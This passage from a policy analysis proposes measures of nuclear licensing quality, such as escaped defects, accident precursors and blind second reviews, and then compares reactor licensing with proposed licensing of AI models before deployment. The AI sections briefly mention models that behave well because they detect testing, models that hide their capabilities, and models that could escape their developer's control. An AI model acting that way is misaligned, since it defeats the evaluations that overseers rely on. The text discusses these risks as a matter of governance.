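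The existing plants are also a poor test of the 18-month limit, since the NRC licensed them long before the limit existed. Their record is more useful for judging the recent cuts in inspections and the faster reviews of license amendments, renewals and power uprates.

### Seven earlier measures

The time estimates in the table are rough. These numbers can mislead even if nobody is dishonest, because most of them also change when the NRC changes its procedures for good reasons.

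| Measure | What it counts | Source | When a change would show | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped defects | Safety-relevant errors that the review should have caught and that someone finds during construction or start-up | Defect reports, construction inspections, the operating license review | One to eight years after a permit | Approve with doubtful points listed as "open", or look less hard during construction |
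| Corrective amendments | License changes that fix a safety error in an approved design or analysis | Public amendment requests | One to five years | Call corrections clarifications |
| Accident precursors | Events and faults that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage | The NRC's precursor program | Two to three years | Use more optimistic risk models |
| Inspection findings | Faults at running plants, rated by significance | Quarterly NRC reports | Within a year | Raise the threshold for recording a fault |
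| Completed inspection hours | The share of planned inspection that took place | Quarterly NRC reports | Within months | Plan fewer hours |
| Staff dissents | Formal objections by reviewers, with managers' replies | NRC files, only partly public | Within months | Discourage objections |
| Serious problems per review hour | Problems that made a company change its design or analysis, divided by staff hours | Safety evaluations and billing records | At the end of each review | Count trivial problems as serious |

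### Errors that come out after approval

Escaped defects come closest to what the two sides disagree about. They should be compared with the errors reviewers did catch:

escape rate = escaped defects ÷ (caught defects + escaped defects).

If reviewers catch 18 serious errors and two more turn up later, the miss rate is 10 percent. Deciding which errors the reviewers should have caught is difficult. A workable rule is to count an error as missed only if the application or the files they audited contained enough information to reveal it.

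Under that rule, TerraPower's containment at Kemmerer can't be counted as an escaped defect, because the staff openly postponed the question. A fair count would therefore also include postponed questions and the number that later forced the company to change something it had already built.

Vogtle's license amendments could serve as a baseline. Its owners needed around 200, but nobody seems to have sorted them into safety corrections and changes made for convenience. A few engineers could probably do that within months. The result would be a fair comparison for Fermi America's AP1000s, which would also have a combined license. It would be less fair for Kemmerer or Long Mott, because a construction permit fixes less of the design than a combined license does.

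### Accident precursors

The NRC's precursor program looks for near misses among the problems that plants report. A faulty condition counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million. The threshold for a sudden event is often higher and differs from plant to plant. In March 2024, a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count as a precursor.

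Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts examined 24 of them closely, and nine qualified as precursors. A tenth precursor, the failure of an emergency diesel generator during a test at Waterford, came from an inspection finding, and the plant had filed no event report about it.

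There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. Hunter found no overall trend within that decade. Emergency generator failures caused 16 precursors in the last three years, which equals the record, though the increase is not statistically significant.

The NRC has used the longer record to justify fewer inspections. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, notes that precursors have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Both descriptions can be right if most of the improvement came before 2015. But the improvement came while the NRC was inspecting plants for about 2,000 hours a year, so it is weak evidence that plants would do as well with much less inspection.

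If precursors average 7.4 a year, 13 or more in one year would be hard to explain by chance. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 13 in a single year about 70 percent of the time, and would reach the equivalent two-year threshold of 22 more than 90 percent of the time. A 25 percent increase would take about 14 years to detect reliably. The count is somewhat more erratic than this calculation assumes, because one fault can count twice. In 2024, a single broken generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania was a precursor for both of the plant's reactors.

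Precursors also differ enormously in how much risk they carry. Two losses of outside power account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74 precursors. A count alone could therefore miss a large increase in danger. Total risk is also a poor measure by itself, because it depends mostly on whether a few large events happened to occur.

The program also publishes its results slowly. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. On that timetable, a report on 2027, the first full year with fewer inspections, will arrive in mid-2028. Outsiders may be able to see individual events sooner in the public database on the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page.

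### Inspection findings and hours

The table adds up the regional figures in the NRC's quarterly report. Green findings are the least serious, and there were no yellow or red ones.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 452 | 480 | 293 | 119 |
| White, or a security finding above green | 14 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Green findings fell by 39 percent in 2025. Plants are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. From July 2025, inspectors aimed for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of the usual number, and the government shutdown that autumn stopped some inspections altogether. The more serious findings did not fall, but there are too few of them to tell a small change from chance.

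Comparisons will be harder because on April 30, 2026, the NRC raised the threshold for recording a green finding. Inspectors now generally need to show an actual effect, such as a safety pump that would not have worked. If a design error only reduces a pump's safety margin, they treat it as minor and leave it out of the public count, though the company still has to fix it. King argues that the old criteria were too subjective and that different inspectors rated similar problems differently. At least one employee formally objected to the new criteria, but the NRC has not published the objection or its reply.

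A better measure is the number of self-revealing findings, which are problems that affect equipment or plant operation before an inspector notices them. This number depends much less on how inspectors interpret the threshold, and King reports that it fell by 25 to 50 percent over 20 years. If lighter inspections miss problems, more of those problems should eventually appear as self-revealing findings.

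The new inspection program started on July 1, 2026. It cuts planned inspection at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

| Area | Hours before | Hours now proposed | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30 percent |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56 percent |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38 percent |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48 percent |
| Performance data, the plant's own problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 | 50 percent |

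These are the staff's February proposals. The commissioners were slightly more cautious and kept a separate team inspection of how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The staff had wanted to make it part of routine work because none of the 12 white findings in ten years under that procedure came from the team visits. That argument is reasonable, but the count excludes any problems a plant fixed because it knew the team was coming.

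NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the changes "right-size our oversight program", according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reported for CNN that the changes make it possible for the industry to police itself more. The staff's own list of drawbacks partly supports this criticism. The staff warn that "some latent issues may be missed" without large team inspections, and that inspectors may be slower to notice the early signs of declining safety.

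Security drills, in which mock attackers test a plant's guards, are one direct measurement the NRC is giving up. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the plants will run the drills themselves while the NRC observes. The agency is also changing how it scores the results, so later scores won't be comparable with earlier ones.

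Completed inspection hours are the quickest measure to show a change, but the cause may be unrelated to licensing deadlines. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) reports that the NRC rated itself red on completing its baseline inspections that year. The agency attributes the rating to the 43-day government shutdown and expects a green rating for 2026. The shutdown had nothing to do with the deadlines, so critics can't fairly count the red rating against them. Plants still went without some inspections, though, and an undetected fault is just as dangerous whatever the reason for the missed inspection.

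The completion rate also depends on how many inspection hours are planned. A site that received 1,245 hours would have scored 62 percent under the old plan and would score 100 percent under the new one. The number of hours is therefore a better measure to track than the completion rate.

### What reviewers find and what they dispute

King's staff compared inspection procedures partly by how many findings each produced per hour. This rate could also help assess license reviews, but it can improve while safety assurance gets worse. Suppose a review finds ten serious problems in 10,000 hours, or one per 1,000 hours. If the NRC halves the hours and finds seven of them, the rate rises to 1.4 per 1,000 hours, but three problems go unnoticed. The total number of problems found therefore matters too. That total can also fall because companies submit better applications, and only a separate check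 of the applications could show whether this happened.

The NRC doesn't publish a count of serious problems, and the number of formal questions no longer works as a substitute. According to the NRC, the staff issued no formal questions on construction permits from April to June 2026, although they finished the Clinch River review and were working on Long Mott then. They presumably raised their concerns in audits and meetings instead. A short list in each safety evaluation of what the company changed because of the review would fill the gap with little work.

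Dissents are just as hard to compare over time, because the NRC changed how it handles them in March 2026 (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, Nuclear News, 2026). King told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve disagreements and that many were "not all that safety significant". The ADVANCE Act had called for a process in which a dissent delays a decision only as much as its importance for safety justifies. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) also recommended faster replies and ways to settle disputes without taking them to senior managers.

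Faster replies should help dissenters, because an objection that takes a year to resolve is unlikely to affect an 18-month review. But resolving disagreements earlier would also reduce the number of formal dissents, a figure that was already easy to misread. The NRC could help outsiders by publishing each objection with its reply, without names or security details.

### Why punctuality and cost do not measure quality

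The NRC's main published licensing measures are whether reviews finish on time and within budget. Missing a flaw can improve both results, since a team that finds one in month 15 and makes the company redo an analysis may finish late.

These figures overstate even the NRC's speed. The share of license amendment reviews finished within the national milestone stayed between 98 and 100 percent from July 2025 to June 2026. The NRC got that result by counting as on time several reviews that took longer than the new 12-month limit, because it had accepted them under the old 24-month limit.

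The targets, like the fee caps, may keep tightening. The NRC aims to cut most schedules and budgets by 15 percent from the milestone or the historical average, whichever is shorter, so fast reviews now can leave later reviewers with less time. A measure of missed errors would show when reviewers had too little time, but measures of punctuality and cost can't.

Outside auditors can judge quality. In June 2026, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) made nine recommendations to make cybersecurity inspections more effective, consistent and efficient. But the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) shows that its two audit reports on the NRC in the six months to March covered only the agency's finances and main management challenges. An audit of the technical quality of license reviews would be more useful for this dispute, but the office is badly short of staff.

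### Second reviews and planted errors

A blind second review would give much better evidence than any of these routine statistics. A new team would examine an application without seeing the first team's findings. If the first team found 12 serious problems, the second found ten, and eight were the same, the first team caught eight of the second team's ten, or about 80 percent. The estimated total is

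12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15.

The teams found 14 different problems between them, so about one is still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams miss problems independently. If some problems are hard for anyone to find, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

License amendments are the best place to start, because there are enough of them and the NRC can still test the old reviews. The second team would get a random mix of amendments approved before and after May 2025, with the dates removed. Suppose it finds that the original reviews missed a serious problem in 10 percent of the older amendments. It would need about 62 amendments from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent, and about 200 from each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent.

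At the median of 184 hours per amendment, the smaller version would take about 22,800 hours, or a year's work for 15 people. The inspection cuts should save about 42,500 hours a year across the country's roughly 55 sites, so the test would use a little more than half of one year's saving. The NRC should hire outside engineers for it, since its own reviewers already have a backlog.

Planted errors can reveal problems that a second review team would also miss. An independent group would insert known errors into copies of old applications and give them to reviewers as an exercise. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get the usual number of hours and the other half fewer. Because only the hours would differ, the results would show whether having less time causes reviewers to miss more errors. To detect a drop in the share of errors caught from 90 to 70 percent, each half would need about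 62 errors.

The exercise has to include errors that are hard to catch. A wrong number in a table is easy to plant and to catch, but an omitted accident scenario, like the boron problem NuScale found late in its first review, is a better test of judgment. Reviewers might also try harder than usual because they know somebody has planted errors. The NRC's security drills have the same weakness, since nuclear plants know about them in advance, but the agency has found them worth running for years.

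### The same reactor in Canada

Canada has already done something close to a second review of one design. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission licensed the construction of a BWRX-300 at Darlington, Ontario, in April 2025, about 29 months after the utility applied. The NRC approved a reactor of the same design at Clinch River less than 15 months after accepting the application.

The difference in review time doesn't show that either regulator did a better job. A useful comparison would list every serious question each regulator raised, excluding those that depend on the site, national law or a later version of the design. Engineers would then check whether the NRC had a good reason not to ask each question that only Canada's regulator asked. They should also do the same for questions that only the NRC asked, because the slower regulator may have missed things too.

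The two regulators have worked together on this design, so they are not fully independent. If the NRC relied on a Canadian finding that was wrong, the comparison wouldn't reveal the error. The comparison also can't test the effect of haste, because the Clinch River reviewers were never short of time.

Darlington will still be useful because its construction is ahead of Clinch River's. When Darlington's builders find a safety problem in the shared design, anyone can check whether the NRC's safety evaluation for Clinch River had already addressed it. This could reveal escaped defects, meaning those the NRC's review missed, years before Clinch River starts up.

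### Thresholds fixed in advance

With seven measures, somebody will nearly always find one that looks bad. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁷ = 30 percent.

Supporters and critics of the deadlines could each pick the measure that best suits their case. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on the definitions, the dates and the results that would change their minds. They should also agree on a response, such as restoring the cut inspection hours if accident precursors exceed a set number.

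When the NRC's commissioners approved changes to the inspection program in January 2026, they told the staff to support any cuts with data and to make sure inspectors could still detect declining safety as early as possible. But the NRC's account of that instruction includes no threshold at which the cuts would be reversed.

An already scheduled check may also be delayed. The NRC was due to evaluate its engineering inspections after January 1, 2027, at the end of their first four-year cycle. King asked the commissioners to drop that evaluation and hold a new one 24 months after the revised inspections begin. The results of the original evaluation would have been the natural baseline for the new ones, although it makes little sense to evaluate a program the NRC has just replaced.

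The thresholds below are suggestions. The first three tests relate most directly to how well reviewers work, while precursors and inspection findings mainly test the lighter oversight of existing plants.

| Test | Result that would favor supporters of faster reviews | Result that would favor critics |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review of 200 amendments from each period | Serious missed problems are no more common after May 2025 | They are at least twice as common |
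| Planted errors | Teams with fewer hours catch about as many | They catch at least 20 percentage points fewer |
| Comparison with Canada | The NRC asked nearly all of the serious questions that apply to both sites, or had a good reason not to | It missed several, and at least one requires a design change |
| Escaped defects and corrective amendments | New AP1000s need no more safety corrections than Vogtle did | They need more, despite the experience from Vogtle |
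| Questions postponed at the permit stage | Companies resolve them without rebuilding anything | The NRC has to choose between an expensive rebuild and a weaker safety case |
| Serious problems found | The number per application holds steady while hours fall | It falls along with the hours, and second reviews find the missing problems |
| Precursors in 2027 and 2028 together | 15 or fewer | 22 or more |
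| Inspection findings | Faults that reveal themselves stay flat or decline | They increase while inspectors find fewer faults first |
| Staff dissents | Managers answer with analysis and sometimes change the decision | Managers cite the schedule, and later events prove the dissenters right |
| Punctuality, cost and years without an accident | None | None |

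## What people on both sides of AI regulation take from nuclear licensing

Pre-deployment approval would require an AI developer to get government permission before it releases or uses a model. Some people who want this for advanced models cite the NRC as an example to follow, or as a warning about how such an agency can lose its independence. Their opponents cite nuclear power as proof that approval systems grow until they stop an industry. The United States has no law requiring pre-deployment approval, but in June 2026 the government got two leading AI companies to withdraw or hold back models.

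### Reactor review as a model

Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former OpenAI safety lead wants releases of advanced models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". The record of nuclear licensing supports redundancy more strongly than it supports taking a long time. NuScale and TerraPower changed their designs in response to careful questions, but much of the time in older reviews was spent waiting.

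Redundancy also works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose two safeguards on an AI model each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. Together they miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but still 1 in 100 if the same trick defeats both. Reactor engineers face this problem too, as when one flood cut the power to several cooling systems at Fukushima. But people trying to misuse an AI model deliberately look for the weak point, whereas a flood hits it by chance.

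Many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern bombs, so they offer little guidance on licensing. The National Interest (2025) begins with President Eisenhower's 1953 warning that the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and looks for lessons about regulating a technology while competing with a rival power. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* objects that comparisons with nuclear war are often used to promote "exclusive licensing" or to divert attention from the harm AI does now to speculative future threats. Reactor licensing gives some support to the worry about exclusive licensing, because its costs are a far greater burden for a single microreactor than for a large plant. A costly review therefore favors companies that are already big.

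Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommends that AI companies regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry did. He calls the companies "hostages of one another" because one company's recklessness can push the rest to follow. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but it worked alongside a federal agency that could shut a plant down. AI companies have so far copied only the self-regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that in September 2026 six of them signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

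### Reactor review as a warning about capture

AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes how the White House took control of the NRC's rules and shortened its reviews. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also objects that the president told the NRC to consult the Energy and Defense Departments on radiation limits. It argues that both departments want to speed up the adoption of AI and lack relevant experience. The charge of inexperience is unfair to the Energy Department, which sets radiation rules for its own sites. The NRC kept the linear model of radiation risk after the president called that model unsound, so it still has some independence.

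Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the same institute, point to a newer conflict of interest. AI companies are investing directly in the reactor companies whose power they plan to use, and this could weaken the reactor companies' safety culture. AI companies have also proposed using their own products in licensing work. No published evidence shows that such an investment has changed a licensing decision. But an investor that needs electricity by a set date has a reason to press for a quick decision and may have more political influence than a small reactor company.

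Opponents of AI licensing fear capture as well. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, since the NRC has licensed reactors for half a century without becoming known for rewarding a president's friends. But the firing of Commissioner Hanson shows how quickly a president can put pressure on a licensing agency. Declining to create an agency doesn't solve the problem, because a government can use other laws against a company it dislikes.

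### Reactor review as a warning about growth

The investor Marc Andreessen made a well-known version of the opposite argument in 2023. He blamed the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, for keeping nuclear power from spreading. He also warned that slowing AI would lead to deaths.

NRC reviews grew, with more questions about each design and slower license renewals. The agency has recently sped up both renewals and new permits, so the growth was not permanent. But the change took decades of complaints, two acts of Congress and a presidential order, which gives the critics some support.

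It is much harder to show that the reviews stopped the industry. In *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, a LessWrong post, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) notes that the NRC licensed 14 reactors in the most recent wave but companies built only two, with heavy support from government loans. The post lists regulation, cheap gas and flat electricity demand as explanations for nuclear power's troubles, and calls them "easy to list, hard to rank". France is a useful check because it had a different regulator. Its reactors ran at only 61 percent of capacity in 1988, so it had little reason to build more. Local opposition also caused some of the damage people attribute to licensing, and it kept a finished plant on Long Island from ever going into service.

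The growth argument is stronger for AI than it was for reactors. Utilities let licenses go unused because they didn't need the electricity, but AI companies have customers waiting for the next model, so a slow review is more likely to be what delays them.

### The reviews proposed or in use

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) that September. The bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its developer would have to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

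S. 2938 would require participation in safety tests but sets no time limit for them and leaves the passing standard for later, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet the bill's safety criteria before release. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. Critics of licensing could fairly say the program is designed to grow, although it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, a safeguard the NRC never had. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

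In an executive order of June 2026, the president told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework in which AI developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create one without an act of Congress.

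That argument was soon tested when, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models days after their release. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a "strained fit" and points out that the Trump administration itself had rescinded the category written for AI models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complains that the decision was based on no formal testing or agreed threshold, and calls the result the "worst version" of a licensing system.

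Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also uses the term "de facto licensing" and notes that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers. The legal group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

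The label fairly describes the effect, since a company that wants to avoid trouble now needs the government's consent. But a reactor applicant can read the rules beforehand, and anyone can read the reasons for the decision. The events of June are therefore weak evidence of how an AI agency with a statute and published standards would behave.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a system in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause and outlines a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast the most advanced models progress. The limit on self-improvement is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter analysis *AI*, explains that the government could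 also block a training run inside a company, and calls this close to "a license to train".

| | Reviewer | Time | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No limit | Fines for a developer that doesn't take part |
| June 2026 order | Group led by the National Security Agency | Up to 30 days before release | None in the published order |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Commerce Department | After release, lasted 19 days | Forced withdrawal |
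| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Federal government | At first release | Vetting of the first users |
| Amodei's plan | Government agencies or testers they license | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before use in AI research | Blocking a release or a training run |

A license to train resembles a construction permit, but it has a different purpose. The NRC can leave questions open at the permit stage because a reactor without fuel can't melt down. Amodei wants companies to assess models before release because a model can go wrong or be stolen while it is still inside the company. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would do less about that danger, because it would bar a developer that doesn't take part in the testing program from releasing a model but not from using it internally.

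*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's plan has had a "chilly reception" outside the company. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Suspicion is reasonable when a leading company asks for rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is an odd thing to request purely for commercial gain.

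### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have started a voluntary version of one part of the plan. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

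The NRC's resident inspectors are the closest nuclear equivalent to evaluators who work inside AI companies. Both are there every day and see things that never appear in a written application. A utility can't end an inspector's assignment, but no law stops Anthropic or OpenAI from ending an evaluator's. Access alone isn't enough, though. An inspector at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw rust on the reactor lid and did not understand what it meant.

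METR has already found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Publishing this shows that the evaluators can release alarming results, but it is a weak test of their independence because Amodei had been giving a similar warning since September. A stronger test would be a report that contradicted the company's safety claims shortly before a valuable release.

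### Five differences from reactor review

The NRC backs its standard of adequate protection with detailed rules and numerical goals. No AI proposal has anything similar yet. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines the incidents that testers should look for, from loss of control to damage to "healthy labor markets", but does not set an acceptable level of risk. Amodei would stop a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, but someone would still have to set the thresholds. AI review today is therefore closer to reactor licensing in 1956, when the government approved Fermi 1 with too little information, than to reactor licensing in 2026.

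Methods for estimating risk are also less developed. Probabilistic risk assessment depends on knowing how often each part of a reactor fails. An AI model has no equivalent list of parts with known failure rates, so evaluators mostly run tests. If a model behaves safely in all of *n* independent tests, the usual 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about

3/*n*.

Showing that an AI model fails less than once in a million uses would take three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Unlike a reactor, a model might also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. The bill covers this possibility under "scheming behavior", which includes hiding true capabilities. But AI companies can learn from millions of real uses within days, so common failures, though not rare disasters, come to light far sooner than they would at a power plant.

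New AI models also arrive much more often than new reactor designs do. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, or 30 a year in total. With a 30-day review, two or three models would be under review at any time. With an 18-month review, there would be 45, and each model would be nine versions out of date when it was approved. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) avoids this problem by proposing rules for large developers instead of individual models. A regulator would then check how a company tests and secures everything it builds, much as NRC inspectors oversee a running plant. The weakness is that a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model.

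The supply of independent experts would limit model reviews more than the time allowed for each review would. If each review took 45,500 hours of work, the amount implied by the fee cap for a construction permit, 30 reviews a year would occupy more than 900 people, whatever the deadline. METR's six evaluators could give each of six Anthropic models about 1,500 hours a year, roughly a thirtieth of the hours for a permit. AI evaluators can automate many tests, so they may not need as many hours, but nobody has established how many are enough. METR's work at both companies also suggests that few organizations are suitable. The NRC also has trouble finding specialists such as graphite experts, though it has had decades to train people.

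Finally, reviewers are less independent if someone with a stake in the result pays them or can dismiss them. Reactor applicants pay the NRC by the hour but can't choose their reviewers, and the president has shown that he can remove a commissioner. An evaluator inside an AI company depends on that company for access, even if its money comes from elsewhere. Moving the work into government would make the evaluator depend on political officials instead. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put AI testing under the energy secretary, who answers to the president and whose department also promotes nuclear power for AI. Congress ended a similar conflict for reactors in 1974. However, the department already has laboratories with relevant skills, so a separate agency would take longer to build.

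### What a time limit needs

The NRC's 18 months is the longest a review should take, whereas Amodei's 60 to 90 days is the shortest time a company must wait. A minimum wait doesn't push reviewers to finish early, but it is useful only if somebody examines the model during that time and can extend the wait if they find a problem.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and finds it so short that he is nearly speechless. Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, six waits would add up to only 84 days. The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the wait is *w* days, and research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the time lost is

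*w*(1 − 1/*r*).

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days lost | 8 days lost |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days lost | 72 days lost |

Häggström is right that a two-week wait would slow present research very little. But the wait delays research more when a new model is a big leap, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown. The wait may be most useful for letting evaluators examine the model before it starts changing its successor.

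A maximum review time has to start when the developer has submitted a complete and final version, since reviewers can't assess safeguards that the company is still changing. The agency needs a written question to answer and enough reviewers to answer it. The clock should pause if the company withholds information, and the agency should publish each pause so that it can't hide its own delays. Without these conditions, reviewers may rush their decisions as the deadline approaches, as some of the evidence on drugs and patents suggests.

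The hardest choice is what happens if time runs out before the reviewers reach a finding. In that case, a reactor company still has no license. The published text of the June 2026 order does not stop a developer from releasing a model once the 30 days are over. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is unclear on this, because a developer might count as taking part while the tests are still going on.

Reviews that miss the deadline are likely to involve the harder cases. Suppose 2 AI models in 100 are dangerous, reviewers finish 80 reviews on time, and one of the dangerous models is among the 20 they don't finish. Automatically releasing those 20 at the deadline would let the dangerous model through, and such a rule rewards companies for answering questions slowly. Automatically refusing them would stop the dangerous model but hold up 19 safe ones, and would let an agency block a model forever without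 giving a reason.

A better rule would extend the hold on the model for a short, fixed period. A named official would then have to approve the model, refuse it or explain publicly what evidence is missing. The company could challenge a refusal in court. None of the proposals above clearly includes such a rule, though Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

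American free speech law may also require time limits on AI licensing reviews. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should protect free speech either way. The Supreme Court ruled in a 1965 film censorship case that a censor must act within a brief, fixed period and that a court must decide promptly. If judges applied this ruling to AI models, an agency could not let a review drag on, and AI developers would have a legal argument against delay that reactor developers have never had.

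### Rejecting the comparison altogether

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* recounts that hundreds of AI and policy experts have signed a statement ranking control of AI with the prevention of nuclear war. It also acknowledges popular objections to the analogy, some of which apply to comparisons with power plants as well. A reactor stays in one place and inspectors can shut it down, but once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall every copy. This makes a check before release more valuable, but a national licensing system can't control copies or rival models from abroad.

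AI is also a general tool. A reactor has one main hazard, the release of radioactive material, so engineers can agree on what they are trying to prevent. The same AI model may help a student, a chemist and a criminal, so its risk depends partly on who uses it. This gives people who prefer to regulate particular uses of AI a good argument when the harms are ordinary ones that existing regulators of medicine or banking already understand. The argument is weaker for a model that could escape its developer's control, because that danger doesn't depend on a customer using it.

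Competition with China is another common objection. Stratfor warns that limits on American models could let Chinese rivals win. A 30-day review shortens a company's lead by at most 30 days on each release, but an 18-month review could erase the lead. Even someone who admires the NRC's methods would therefore be wrong to copy its timetable.

Häggström rejects gradual measures for the opposite reason. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says the only sensible response is to stop the car. Reactor licensing assumes that engineers know how to build a safe reactor and that reviewers can recognize one. If nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI model safe, more careful review can't supply that knowledge, and reviewers should reject every application. Amodei believes safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.
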